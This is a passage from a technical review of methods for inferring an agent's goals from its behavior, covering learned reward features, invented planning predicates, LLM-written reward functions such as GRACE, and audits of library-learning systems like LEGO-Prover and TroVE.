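$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Any two states on a trace form a training pair, and the network should rate the earlier one higher. Training also pushes the network to rate all the starting states equally, and all the end states equally. The traces averaged 39 states. One trace of that length provides 741 pairs, and ten provide about 7,500, including the pairs of starting states and the pairs of end states.

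The new feature joins the reward with a weight of zero, and the robot returns to the push it couldn't explain:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\big(\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $\Phi(\tau)$ is the vector of feature totals along the robot's planned path, $\Phi(\tau_H)$ is the same vector for the path as the push altered it, and $\alpha$ is a step size. The weights penalize features, so if the push reduced the total closeness to the laptop, the penalty on closeness rises and the robot plans a path farther from the laptop.

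Closeness to the laptop is a new primitive, because no combination of the robot's old features could express it. Two arm positions can be equally high above the table, with the cup equally upright, and still differ in their distance from the laptop.

### Traces against demonstrations

The main alternative was deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a network on task demonstrations to compute the whole reward from the raw state. Bobu and colleagues compared the two methods on a real robot arm in three tasks. In each, the robot had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third: closeness to a laptop, distance from the table, or closeness to a person. The researchers also gave deep inverse reinforcement learning the two known features and more data, since its demonstrations averaged 61 states.

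They measured the error of each learned reward on 10,000 positions the arm could reach, many of them far from the training data. The reward built from feature traces was closer to the true reward than the rival method's at every amount of data, and only the trace-based reward improved with more traces. Paths planned with it also scored significantly better under the true reward.

Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features had somewhat higher errors than an expert's, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Rewards built from these features were still more accurate than those the rival method learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. All the participants had technical backgrounds, and experts supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the study mainly shows that technical users can teach a feature.

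*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) explains why demonstrations do worse than feature traces. Someone who steers the cup around a laptop may want to avoid the laptop, or may simply like curved paths. A feature trace is about only one feature, so the network doesn't have to learn what matters and how much at the same time. In the same paper, people also teach every feature of a reward from scratch. That method usually beat deep inverse reinforcement learning too, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

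The researchers helped the network by choosing which part of the raw state it received. That state had 27 numbers for the positions of the robot's joints and nearby objects, plus the orientation of its hand. Training on positions and orientation together proved surprisingly difficult because of accidental correlations in the raw state, so the reported results come from networks that received only positions or only orientation, whichever the feature needed. Choosing between them requires knowing roughly what the feature is.

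### Predicates that help a robot plan

Researchers in robot planning also learn new terms from raw observations, but they usually choose among them by how well they help a planner succeed. In this field, a predicate is a true-or-false property of one or more objects, such as "the robot is holding the cup". Each action has preconditions and effects stated in predicates. For instance, grasping a cup requires an empty hand and makes "holding the cup" true. A planner uses these rules to find a promising sequence of actions before it works out the exact movements. If important predicates are missing, the search can take too long to be practical. These predicates can be computed directly from poses or camera images, whereas predicate invention in logic programming builds new terms from existing relations.

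Li, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, introduced IVNTR, which learns predicates as neural networks from demonstrations. Nobody labels the states as true or false. The system guesses how each action affects a predicate and checks whether any network can fit the guess:

1. It assigns each action a value of +1 (makes the predicate true), −1 (makes it false) or 0 (leaves it alone).
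2. It trains a network to match. For an action marked +1, the output should be "false" before the action and "true" after it. For an action marked 0, the output should stay the same.
3. It uses the remaining error to choose the next guess, and keeps every network whose error is low enough.
4. From the resulting pool, it selects a set of predicates that lets a planner reproduce the demonstrations with little searching.

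Bad guesses tend to produce contradictory labels. Suppose the system guesses that looking at an object and grasping it both make some predicate true. In the demonstrations, the robot grasps an object right after looking at it. The predicate should then be true in the state between the two actions, because the robot has just looked at the object, and also false, because it is about to grasp it. No network can output both values for the same state, so the error stays high. One of the test domains has ten actions, which gives $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible guesses for each type of predicate, and the system tries those with few effects first.

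Li and colleagues trained IVNTR on tasks with few objects and tested it on tasks with more. In one domain, a robot trained with at most one climbing platform and then had to plan with two. Across six simulated domains, IVNTR solved an average of 77% of the unseen tasks, while no rival method passed 35% in any domain. On a real four-legged robot, it scored 0.778 and 0.546 in two domains, compared with 0.833 and 0.592 for planners that an expert built by hand.

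In another test, the researchers replaced the guessed effects with those of the expert's own predicates. Success on unseen block-stacking tasks fell from 82.0% to 62.8%, so the predicates that worked best for planning differed from the ones the expert had thought of. Such predicates help a robot plan, but this result gives an observer no reason to expect them to match the terms people would naturally use to state an agent's goal.

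### Predicates as programs and questions

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) represents predicates as short Python programs that can query a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The program for "holding a block" first checks the robot's fingers and returns "false" if they are wide open. Otherwise, it crops the camera image to the robot and the block and queries the model about whether the robot is holding the block. Other programs build on existing predicates. For example, "on the plate" is true of a block that sits directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate.

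The program for "holding" is a new atom in this report's sense if the old language had no access to the image. "On the plate" adds no new information about the scene, but its recursion may let the language express more, depending on which operators the language already has.

The vision-language model also proposes the predicates, in response to three kinds of prompt. The first gives it examples of states where an action succeeded and states where it failed, and asks for code that distinguishes them. The second gives it states before or after an action and asks what changed. The third asks for logical extensions of existing predicates. Many proposals are useless, so the system selects a set that accurately predicts when actions will succeed, favoring simpler sets. Once it has found enough successful plans, it switches to a score that rewards efficient planning. The robot collects its own data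 by trying out plans, so it needs no demonstrations. Liang and colleagues found that the system learned from less experience than rival approaches in five simulated domains and handled unfamiliar tasks better.

Pix2Pred, the system in *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), simplifies this further by turning each visual predicate into a direct question, such as whether there are no objects on top of the table. A vision-language model looks at images from a few demonstrations and proposes predicates, often more than 100. The system then adds them one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a planning score.

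On a real robot, Pix2Pred learned to clean a table from six demonstrations and to operate a juicer from ten, all filmed from a person's point of view. When tested on new objects, rooms and goals, it planned correctly in all 15 cleaning trials and in 10 of 15 juicer trials. A vision-language model that planned directly after seeing the same demonstrations succeeded in 11 cleaning trials and 5 juicer trials. In simulation, Pix2Pred failed entirely when it kept every proposed predicate instead of selecting among them. Letting the language model select the predicates also gave worse results, because it chose redundant ones such as "raw" alongside "cooked". All the failures on the real robot came from the model misjudging whether a predicate was true in an image.

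### What the prompt decides

The systems described so far assume that the world changes only when the robot acts. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and learns predicates together with processes that run on their own after a delay, such as a jug filling under a tap. A language model proposes the predicates, and the system keeps those that best explain the recorded events, favoring fewer predicates and simpler processes.

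ExoPredicator started with one or two demonstrations in each of five simulated domains and was tested on 50 larger tasks per domain. It solved nearly all of them in three domains (pouring coffee, toppling dominoes and steering a ball with fans) and over 80% in the other two (boiling water and growing plants). A reinforcement learning system with 1,000 times as much practice did much worse. VisualPredicator's way of modeling actions also did much worse, even though the researchers gave it all the predicates it needed.

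However, the prompts narrow the choice of predicates considerably. They specify which predicate the robot is trying to make true, and they rule out predicates based on raw coordinates, distance or alignment, as well as composites that combine other predicates with "and", "or" or "not". The ban on composites is appealing here because it steers the language model away from terms that only rename combinations of old ones. But the ban on distances would exclude closeness to a laptop, the feature that people taught the robot arm.

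The ban on composite predicates may also have made the system fail some tasks. In the water-boiling task, the tap spills if there is no jug under it or if the jug is full. ExoPredicator learned only the first condition. It allows only one process for each effect, on the theory that a more refined predicate can make up for this limit. The researchers' hand-made version includes a predicate with an "or" for this purpose, but the prompt forbids the language model from proposing one.

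Another prompt comes close to suggesting an answer. In the domino domain, some goals are impossible because the red dominoes are too heavy to topple. The prompt for failed attempts includes a note that colors may stand for hidden properties, with "too-heavy" as an example. The system invented a predicate for immovable dominoes in this domain. A predicate based only on color would have worked just as well, because the heavy dominoes were the red ones. For the same reason, "red ball" works as well as "heavy" in the collector's training rooms.

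### Combining guesses with training

IVNTR's blind search over effects is slow, and a language model's guesses can be wrong. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) combines the two in a system called UniPred. A language model guesses which actions make a predicate true or false. UniPred trains a neural network on that guess, as IVNTR does, then returns the network's error to the language model as a score from 0 to 100 to guide the next guess.

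In three simulated domains, UniPred learned three to four times faster than IVNTR, with equal or slightly higher success rates. In the slowest domain, matching tools to screws and bolts, learning took about 3.3 hours instead of 12.5, and both methods solved every test task. UniPred also handles conditions such as "no toys are left on the table", which the original IVNTR could not use properly. UniPred computes these conditions from simpler predicates instead of treating them as direct effects of an action.

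Wang and colleagues then tested planning from real camera images after 20 demonstrations in each of two domains. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks for which each method found a working plan.

| Method | Cleaning a table | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| IVNTR with UniPred's selection step | 90.0 | 96.0 |
| Pix2Pred with correct predicates and some correct labels | 73.3 | 87.3 |
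| Pix2Pred with correct predicates | 33.3 | 18.0 |
| Vision-language model with hand-written rules | 11.3 | 30.0 |

IVNTR did almost as well once it had the new selection step, so the language model's guesses mostly saved time. Pix2Pred had difficulty even when the researchers gave it the right predicates, because it still had to determine from cluttered images whether they were true. It used GPT-4o for this, and newer models may well do better. Without carefully written prompts, Pix2Pred also failed to propose "hand empty", which it had invented in one of Athalye and colleagues' simulated domains. When a real robot carried out the plans, UniPred scored 0.777 and 0.867, compared with 0.872 and 0.950 for a person choosing each action.

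### Could any of these methods find weight?

The methods differ in where a new term comes from and in what decides whether it stays.

| Method | Source of candidates | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | A person's demonstration of one feature | The person |
| IVNTR | Search over the effects of actions | Network error, then planning |
| VisualPredicator | Three kinds of prompt | Predicting when actions succeed, then planning |
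| Pix2Pred | A prompt with demonstrations | Planning |
| ExoPredicator | Prompts that name the robot's goal | Fit to recorded events, and simplicity |
| UniPred | A language model's guesses about effects | Network error, then planning |

All of these methods can produce new atoms, and a goal program could use any of them. For example, "nothing on the table" could be part of somebody's goal. But the planning systems are given the goal. Their designers supply the predicates that state it, and the invented predicates describe what the robot has to check or bring about along the way. A "novel goal" given to Pix2Pred is a new combination of the predicates it started with.

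Weight would be a poor candidate under these criteria. Carrying a heavy object in the room takes the same moves as carrying a light one, so heavy(x) would not help a planner. Weight did matter for planning in the domino domain, but only because it determined which dominoes could fall.

IVNTR and UniPred have a more basic difficulty with weight. They invent only predicates whose truth can change during a task, and their designers supply the fixed ones, such as an object's color. An object's weight never changes in the room, so every action would have the value 0. A network that always outputs "true" fits those values perfectly, so the training signal contains no information about which objects are heavy.

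These systems could also mistake what an agent wants for what it is able to do. IVNTR and UniPred work out an action's preconditions by listing the predicates that were true every time the action succeeded. Because every object the collector lifts in its training rooms is a red ball, they would treat being red and being a ball as preconditions for anyone to lift an object. This method is reasonable for learning from a demonstrator who is showing what works, but for an observer the same regularity is the main evidence about the collector's goal.

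An observer could change the selection rule to keep predicates that improve predictions of which objects the agent fetches. It could also adapt VisualPredicator's first prompt by showing a model the objects the agent fetched and those it left, and asking for code that distinguishes them. None of the systems described here does either. The rest of their methods for proposing, training and selecting predicates would not need to change, but in the training rooms "red and ball" would distinguish the two groups perfectly.

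Feature traces avoid that problem because the teacher can vary one thing at a time. Someone who knew about the weights could move the robot from the heaviest object to the lightest, using objects of several colors and shapes. Bobu and colleagues reasonably assume that a person who has just corrected a robot knows what the correction was about. But the observer in the room can't ask the collector for traces, and neither can someone studying an animal or a trained network. A researcher could provide traces for the agent, but would first have to suspect that weight was the missing feature.

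Deep inverse reinforcement learning trains its network on the agent's own behavior, without a teacher. If the recordings include scale readings, it can in principle learn a reward that depends on weight. It is also the least constrained of these methods, so it may instead learn a different reward that fits the recorded behavior, as its results on the robot arm suggest.

### Reading a learned predicate

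People should be able to understand a goal inferred with such terms. IVNTR's predicates have names like "P2_1", so a reader has to work out their meaning from the actions that use them. In the domain with the container, for example, the robot can pick up platforms only while P1_1 is true, and grasping the target makes P1_1 false. P1_1 might mean "the robot is not yet holding the target", but the network could be responding to anything else that changes at the same moment. "The agent wants P1_1 to stay true" would be a testable claim about a goal, but not a very informative one.

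Feature traces make this easier because the teacher has a name for the feature, and researchers can plot its values around the arm to check whether they look right. Programs are even easier to read, but their names can mislead. If a program queries a vision-language model about whether an object is heavy, the answer may depend on the object's size or material. The inferred goal would then include the word "heavy" even though nothing had measured weight. Running the program on twin rooms would expose the problem.

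In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) note that IVNTR's networks are hard to interpret, and argue that vision-language models can be unreliable when one question covers a complicated concept, such as whether a jug is full. They prefer to ask about simple properties and combine the answers with logical rules. In simulated tower-building tasks, their method learned readable rules such as "stone blocks go on the first level". It needed 243 positive and negative examples on average, or 77 when the researchers picked them by hand. But users had to supply all the basic predicates, and the rules are easy to read partly because they contain no new ones.

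### The limits of sensors and training data

Learning from raw observations weakens the earlier proof about twin situations without removing it. Write $r(\tau)$ for everything the sensors record along a trajectory. For any goal program $g$ built from functions of that recording,

$$r(\tau) = r(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; g(\tau) = g(\tau')$$

An agent with a scale under the floor can distinguish two rooms that differ only in the weight of a cube. If its only sensor is a camera and the cubes look identical, a larger network or a better vision-language model won't help it tell the rooms apart. The robot arm's raw state did not include how full the cup was, so if a person minded spills only when the cup was full, the network could not have learned this even from perfect traces.

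Designers often choose a system's sensory inputs knowing what it will need to learn. ExoPredicator sets aside the problem of perception by supplying every object feature that a relevant predicate might need. Athalye and colleagues assume that the robot can see all the relevant objects, and they describe each object by hand. These are sensible ways to study one problem at a time, but an observer trying to infer an unknown goal must also work out which objects and features are relevant.

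Even with the right sensor, a network learns only the distinctions that its training data require. If a laptop sits in the same place in every trace, "close to the laptop" and "close to this spot on the table" fit the traces equally well. Bobu and colleagues therefore also tested the feature with the laptop in a place not seen in training, and collected 40 traces for that version instead of 20. Most of UniPred's remaining failures on the real robot came from networks misjudging predicates in situations unlike their training data. In the collector's training rooms, a network with access to both the camera and the scale could fit every choice by reading either one.

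## Language models as a source of goal vocabulary

A language model can write a goal as an ordinary Python function, so the observer doesn't have to design a goal language first by listing atoms and operators by hand. Someone still has to choose what data the function receives. The model can also split the function into parts and name them, drawing on the code and text it was trained on.

Python is universal, so it can express any computable goal about those data, but it can't recover information missing from them. If the function receives scale readings as well as the labels from the room with the marked zone, "heavy" can be defined in one line. That definition is a new atom relative to the designers' language, but within Python every named part is a defined primitive.

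A language model changes both the prior over programs and which programs the search can reach. It favors programs that resemble what people have written, rather than programs with few symbols, as a length prior does. For example, a test for prime numbers takes several lines of arithmetic, so a blind search would need a very long time to find it, but a language model can write it on the first attempt.

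### How GRACE infers a reward

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, infer goals from demonstrations in this way. Their system starts with recordings of an expert and of an agent that acts at random. A language model reads some of the expert recordings and writes a first set of reward functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number. An evolutionary search then improves them:

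1. It scores each function by how well it separates expert states from the others.
2. It picks functions to revise, at random but favoring those with high scores.
3. It gives the language model the code of each chosen function, some states that the function scored badly, and the values it gave them. The language model returns a revised function, called a mutation.
4. It keeps the best functions, old or new, and repeats.

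The score in the first step is the fitness function:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s \in S_n}[\log(1 - D_r(s))], \qquad D_r(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $S_e$ is the set of expert states, $S_n$ is the set of negative states, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the learning agent would take the recorded action. $D_r(s)$ estimates the probability that a state came from the expert. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is 0.25, a reward of 2 gives an estimate of 0.97 and a reward of −4 gives 0.07. A good reward function therefore gives high values to expert states and low values to negative states.

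"Red balls in the zone" and "heavy objects in the zone" would have equal values in every state from the collector's training rooms, so their fitness would be equal. The formula doesn't penalize length either, so the choice between them would depend on which one the language model happened to write.

GRACE can also collect more data by training an agent on the best reward so far, adding the agent's recordings to the negative set, and resuming the search. This exposes a wrong reward if an agent that maximizes it behaves differently from the expert. Sapora and colleagues did this ten times per task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, but judged it unnecessary in their other two test domains. This step would not help with the collector, because in the training rooms an agent trained on "red balls" would do exactly what the collector does, and its recordings would lower the fitness of both goals equally.

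### Results with eight demonstrations

BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Sapora and colleagues used 20 levels, including three new ones that the language model could not have seen in training. The expert recordings came from a program that solves the levels optimally. With eight recordings per task, the inferred rewards were higher for expert states than for negative states throughout the test data.

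The researchers then trained agents on these rewards. They compared these agents' success rates with those of agents trained on the true reward and agents trained with GAIL, an imitation method that trains a neural network to recognize expert behavior.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 recordings | GRACE, 8 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open two doors in order | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
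| Open a door identified by its location | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Place an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Swap two balls between rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE needed far less data than GAIL and usually did better. When the task was to open a door identified by its location, agents trained on GRACE's rewards even did better than agents trained on the true reward, probably because GRACE's rewards give partial credit for getting closer, while the true reward gives credit only for success. The success rates therefore reflect how easily an agent can learn from a reward as well as whether the reward specifies the right goal.

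The new levels are the best test of whether answers were memorized, but on two of them even the true reward almost never produced a successful agent. On the third, GRACE's reward led to success 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward. GRACE's reward had perfectly separated the expert states from the negative ones, so its fitness gave no sign of this shortfall.

Sapora and colleagues describe two ways in which GRACE inferred the wrong goal. For the task with two doors, it often produced a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. For the task with two balls, it sometimes produced a reward for picking up and dropping both, wherever they landed. An agent acting at random rarely opens the right doors in the wrong order, so the negative set contained few examples that would expose the first mistake. The researchers note that adding a suitable negative example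 fixes such errors. But a person can choose that example only if they know what the inferred goal leaves out.

The MuJoCo results also show that a reward can be useful without stating a recognizable goal. The reward that GRACE wrote for a one-legged hopping robot refers to the numbers in the state only by their positions in a list. It falls as either of the first two numbers moves away from zero, although a code comment describes negative values as earning a bonus. Agents trained on GRACE's rewards for this robot scored 2,143 on average, close to the 2,212 scored by agents trained on the true reward.

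### What GRACE's library contains

In the BabyAI setting with many tasks, Sapora and colleagues counted the functions that the language model created and reused. The number of new functions fell sharply after generation 10. The function *agent_pos* was reused at least five times, and *Goal* became heavily used after the language model reorganized the code at generation 30.

These counts are weak evidence for a growing goal vocabulary. Each mutation starts from the code of an earlier reward, so any function the language model doesn't change carries over to the next generation. New functions would also appear less often once the existing rewards fit the data. Sapora and colleagues did not report a comparison with a version that writes every reward from scratch.

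The functions also had little new to detect. The BabyAI state is an array with three numbers for each cell, giving the type of object, its color, and further details such as whether a door is locked. A test for a red ball checks two of those numbers. In a published example of the code, the reward function finds its target by looking up words from the written instruction, such as "red" and "ball", in tables of numeric codes, so the demonstrations only have to show what counts as reaching the target. An early version of the function accepted any position next to the object, while a later one required the agent to face it.

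GRACE shows that a language model can quickly assemble a working reward from features the designers encoded. It leaves open whether the library adds new atoms and whether the search picks the right goal when several fit.

### Naming the parts

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) separates the jobs that GRACE leaves to one language model. A language model writes programs from task descriptions, and a conventional search looks for programs the model missed. Stitch, the compression method described earlier, then extracts the parts that the programs share. Finally, a language model names and briefly describes each part based on how programs use it.

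In text editing, the language model solved several tasks by writing "a or e or i or o or u". Stitch extracted this expression as *fn_42*, and the documentation step renamed it *vowel_regex*. Later programs used "not vowel" for consonants. A blind search would have to consider $26^5$, or about 12 million, combinations of five letters. The term is a defined primitive, since it expands into letters and "or", but the language model's knowledge of English made it feasible to find.

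Grand and colleagues measured what each component contributed. The table gives the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs.

| Version | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder with language guidance | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and conventional search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO without search or documentation | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
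| LILO without search | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Adding Stitch's unnamed parts made the language model perform worse in every domain, including a drop of 23 percentage points in text editing. Naming and describing the parts recovered some of that loss, but the language model alone still did better. With conventional search included, the library made almost no difference in two domains and improved results by 11 points in drawing, where they varied widely between runs.

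The library helped more when the search had no language model. Grand and colleagues froze each library and gave it to a conventional search without task descriptions. LILO's library gave this search some of the language model's knowledge, even though the search used no English. In text editing, the search solved 22.0% of tasks with the starting language, 41.6% with DreamCoder's library and 64.3% with LILO's.

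The documentation was sometimes wrong. For example, one description of a polygon-drawing function confuses a constant side length with one that doubles. Later prompts include these descriptions, so an error can mislead the language model when it writes more programs.

### Counting reuse

If a library is useful because its parts are reusable, those parts should appear in more than one solution. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether this happens in two well-known systems. LEGO-Prover builds a library of lemmas, or intermediate results, for proving theorems in the proof checker Isabelle, and TroVE builds one of Python functions for solving mathematics problems. Both had been reported to be more accurate than methods without a library.

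The audit counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in at least two solutions. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 were among the inputs to its successful proof attempts. One appeared word for word in two solutions. A search by name, which also catches lemmas with small edits, found six that appeared in two solutions and none in three.

TroVE's final libraries contained 15 learned functions. Two of them, tests for prime numbers and perfect squares, were successfully reused a total of three times in 3,201 questions. When the researchers stopped TroVE from calling library functions but kept the number of attempts the same, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

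Lemmas might still help as examples to adapt. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) tested this by measuring how much of a lemma's text one would have to delete or replace for it to match part of a proof. Lemmas that LEGO-Prover retrieved for a problem resembled the resulting proof more than other lemmas did, so the system was using them. But the retrieved lemmas were no more likely than the others to resemble two different proofs. Most seemed too specific to help with a second problem.

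### Gains at equal cost

Greater use of computation explained most of LEGO-Prover's reported improvements. LEGO-Prover runs a second process that works on lemmas while the first writes proofs. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimated that each attempt used about six times as much computation as an attempt with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method without a library, and 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

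| Language model | Without a library | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

The rows cover different subsets of the problems, so only comparisons within a row are fair. With GPT-4o and o3-mini, the library's advantage disappears once the budgets match.

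*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for TroVE. The original study reported 20% accuracy for TroVE and 12% for a version without a library. However, TroVE makes 15 attempts at each problem and chooses an answer by majority vote, while the version without a library had apparently made only one. With 15 attempts, that version reached 24%, compared with 22% for TroVE when the researchers reran it. Correcting an error in how TroVE chose its answer raised its accuracy to 25%, which was not significantly better than the version without a library.

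These audits cover two systems, mostly on mathematics problems, and used language models that have since been far surpassed. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the problems TroVE worked on share few parts that Python's standard libraries don't already provide. The results don't rule out useful libraries elsewhere. VeriBase, the software-verification library described earlier, improved success rates.

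GRACE needs the same kind of check. It makes about 2,000 calls to a language model for each MuJoCo task. A fair comparison would ask the model for 2,000 separate reward functions and keep the one with the highest fitness. If that worked as well, neither code reuse nor evolutionary search would explain GRACE's results. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate such libraries, points out that a claim about equal budgets also needs a common rule for counting resources. For a goal library, the count should include the resources used to gather the recordings it was built from.

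### Libraries built from traces and episodes

Some papers on newer systems do report benefits after accounting for computation. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoLib, which extracts skills and written advice from a language model's own solutions. Each item gets credit for how much it improves the model's solutions. If solutions written with a skill score 0.6 on average and those without it score 0.4, the skill's credit is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the same amount of computation, EvoLib outperformed methods that work on each problem separately, as well as other methods that keep a memory.

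EvoLib has no answer key, so the language model grades its own solutions. In reasoning tasks, it treats the majority answer as correct. This can work well when wrong answers vary and correct answers match, but in the collector's training rooms most attempts would probably give "red balls". Self-grading would then credit the terms that helped produce that answer.

*Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of reuse. Its agent, TheoryCoder-2, plays a series of simple games. A language model writes abstract actions such as "pick up" and "unlock", and Python functions that check whether predicates are true. After learning these in two BabyAI levels, the agent needed about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (units of text that the model processes) for each of three harder levels that combined them, compared with about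 45,000 per level when it started from nothing. Over all 13 games, reuse cut the total from 268,241 tokens to 121,529, including the tokens spent learning the abstractions, but Ahmed and colleagues found that it did not improve the agent's ability to solve the games.

They also found that the meaning of a learned predicate could depend on a small choice in how people had encoded the game. When the state listed open and closed doors as different kinds of object, the language model wrote functions based on the false assumption that open doors would vanish from the state. When each door had one entry with "closed" and "locked" as properties, the functions were consistently correct.

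A library of concepts can also start from raw measurements. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) begin with recordings of simulated physics and a list of labels such as "bounce". For each label, a language model evolves a program that detects when the pattern occurs. The fitness function rewards detectors that give similar results for similar recordings, and it penalizes long or slow programs. It also has a novelty term, which favors detectors whose output differs from that of the existing library. This term directly discourages adding a second name for the same pattern, and few of the methods described so far have anything like it.

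Memery and Subr then use the detectors as terms in reward programs, but the method doesn't infer goals, because people state them in words. It would probably also undervalue weight, because it compares recordings only by the positions of objects and so treats twin situations with identical movements as the same. A detector that distinguishes these situations lowers the match that the fitness function rewards, although the novelty term may favor it.

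They also compared people's labels with a language model's. In a pool game, a model that chose shots using the detectors succeeded 80.7% of the time with people's labels and 80.4% with the language model's, compared with 45.8% when it used images alone. In a puzzle about removing objects so that another one falls, the success rate was 54.5% with people's labels and 45.3% with the language model's. In the earlier pattern-building study, the parts people stored also suited later tasks better than those a language model stored.

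### Concepts inherited from people

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, supplies far more concepts than any designer would list. LILO's designers didn't have to provide "vowel", and a language model given scale readings would need no special training to produce "heavy". This is a strong argument for using language models as a source of vocabulary when inferring what people want. People's goals usually involve distinctions that matter to them, and somebody has probably written about most of these. Even the color of a rug, which designers had to add to the bedroom-game language by hand, is an ordinary concept in English.

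The argument is weaker for a trained network, whose goal comes from whatever training happened to reward. People have had no reason to name most of the properties that such a network might respond to. In CoinRun, one part of a network produced its highest values just before the wall at the end of a level, and researchers described this pattern only after experimenting on the agent.

A goal that English has no word for may still have a short program. In the mazes with colored shapes, for example, trained agents were drawn partly by shape and partly by color, and a weighted sum can express that mixture. Goals that depend on a complicated function of many measurements are harder. Python can express them, but a language model may almost never propose them. If it writes a particular program once in a million attempts, 2,000 independent attempts have about a 0.2% chance of producing it. GRACE's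 feedback on errors can improve those odds, provided that some simpler program already fits part of the behavior.

GRACE's results for a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, show some sign of this difficulty. Agents trained on its rewards scored 5,809 with one language model and 5,921 with another, while GAIL scored 6,521 with 200 recordings. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason about such long numeric arrays. But GRACE did better than GAIL on a simulated four-legged robot, so the comparison is far from decisive.

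An observer could also mistake an unfamiliar goal for a familiar one. Suppose a network collects objects according to a strange function of weight, color and temperature that agrees with "heavy" 95% of the time. A language model would probably suggest "heavy" early, and an observer using the noisy choice rule could attribute the other 5% of the network's choices to mistakes. The chance that some ordinary concept will fit this well grows with the number of them the model can try.

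### Evidence that could decide between these views

The systems described here worked mostly toward goals that people had designed. BabyAI's experts followed English instructions, and the Android experts completed tasks such as setting a timer. Success on these goals supports using human concepts to describe human tasks, but provides little evidence about goals that a network acquired by accident.

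A better experiment would train agents to pursue two groups of goals. One group would have short English names, such as "heavy". The other would combine the same measurements in ways that no one has named, with the simplest formula for each goal matched in length to those in the first group. A language model and a search that doesn't use pretraining would each write goal programs for both groups, using the same amount of compute. The programs would be judged by how well they predict the agents' choices between new objects. If the language model's advantage held for the unnamed goals too, the limits of human vocabulary would matter little in practice. If the advantage disappeared, or if the model kept returning the nearest familiar concept, the worry about those limits would be justified.

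Researchers could also hide the names of the measurements, for example by replacing "weight" with "feature 3". A large drop in accuracy would mean that the language model had relied on the names more than on the agent's behavior. LILO's trouble with unnamed functions suggests that some drop is likely.

Somebody chose the planted goals, so the most informative test would use networks whose goals are unknown. In the mazes with colored shapes, one fitted score per object predicted the agents' more frequent choice in about 90% of new pairings. Language models could write goal programs from the same recordings, and researchers could compare the programs' accuracy with that figure. If the programs came close, that would support the view that inherited concepts are enough, at least in simple mazes. Programs that were still less accurate after much more search would suggest that the networks were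 responding to something the language model doesn't readily put into code.
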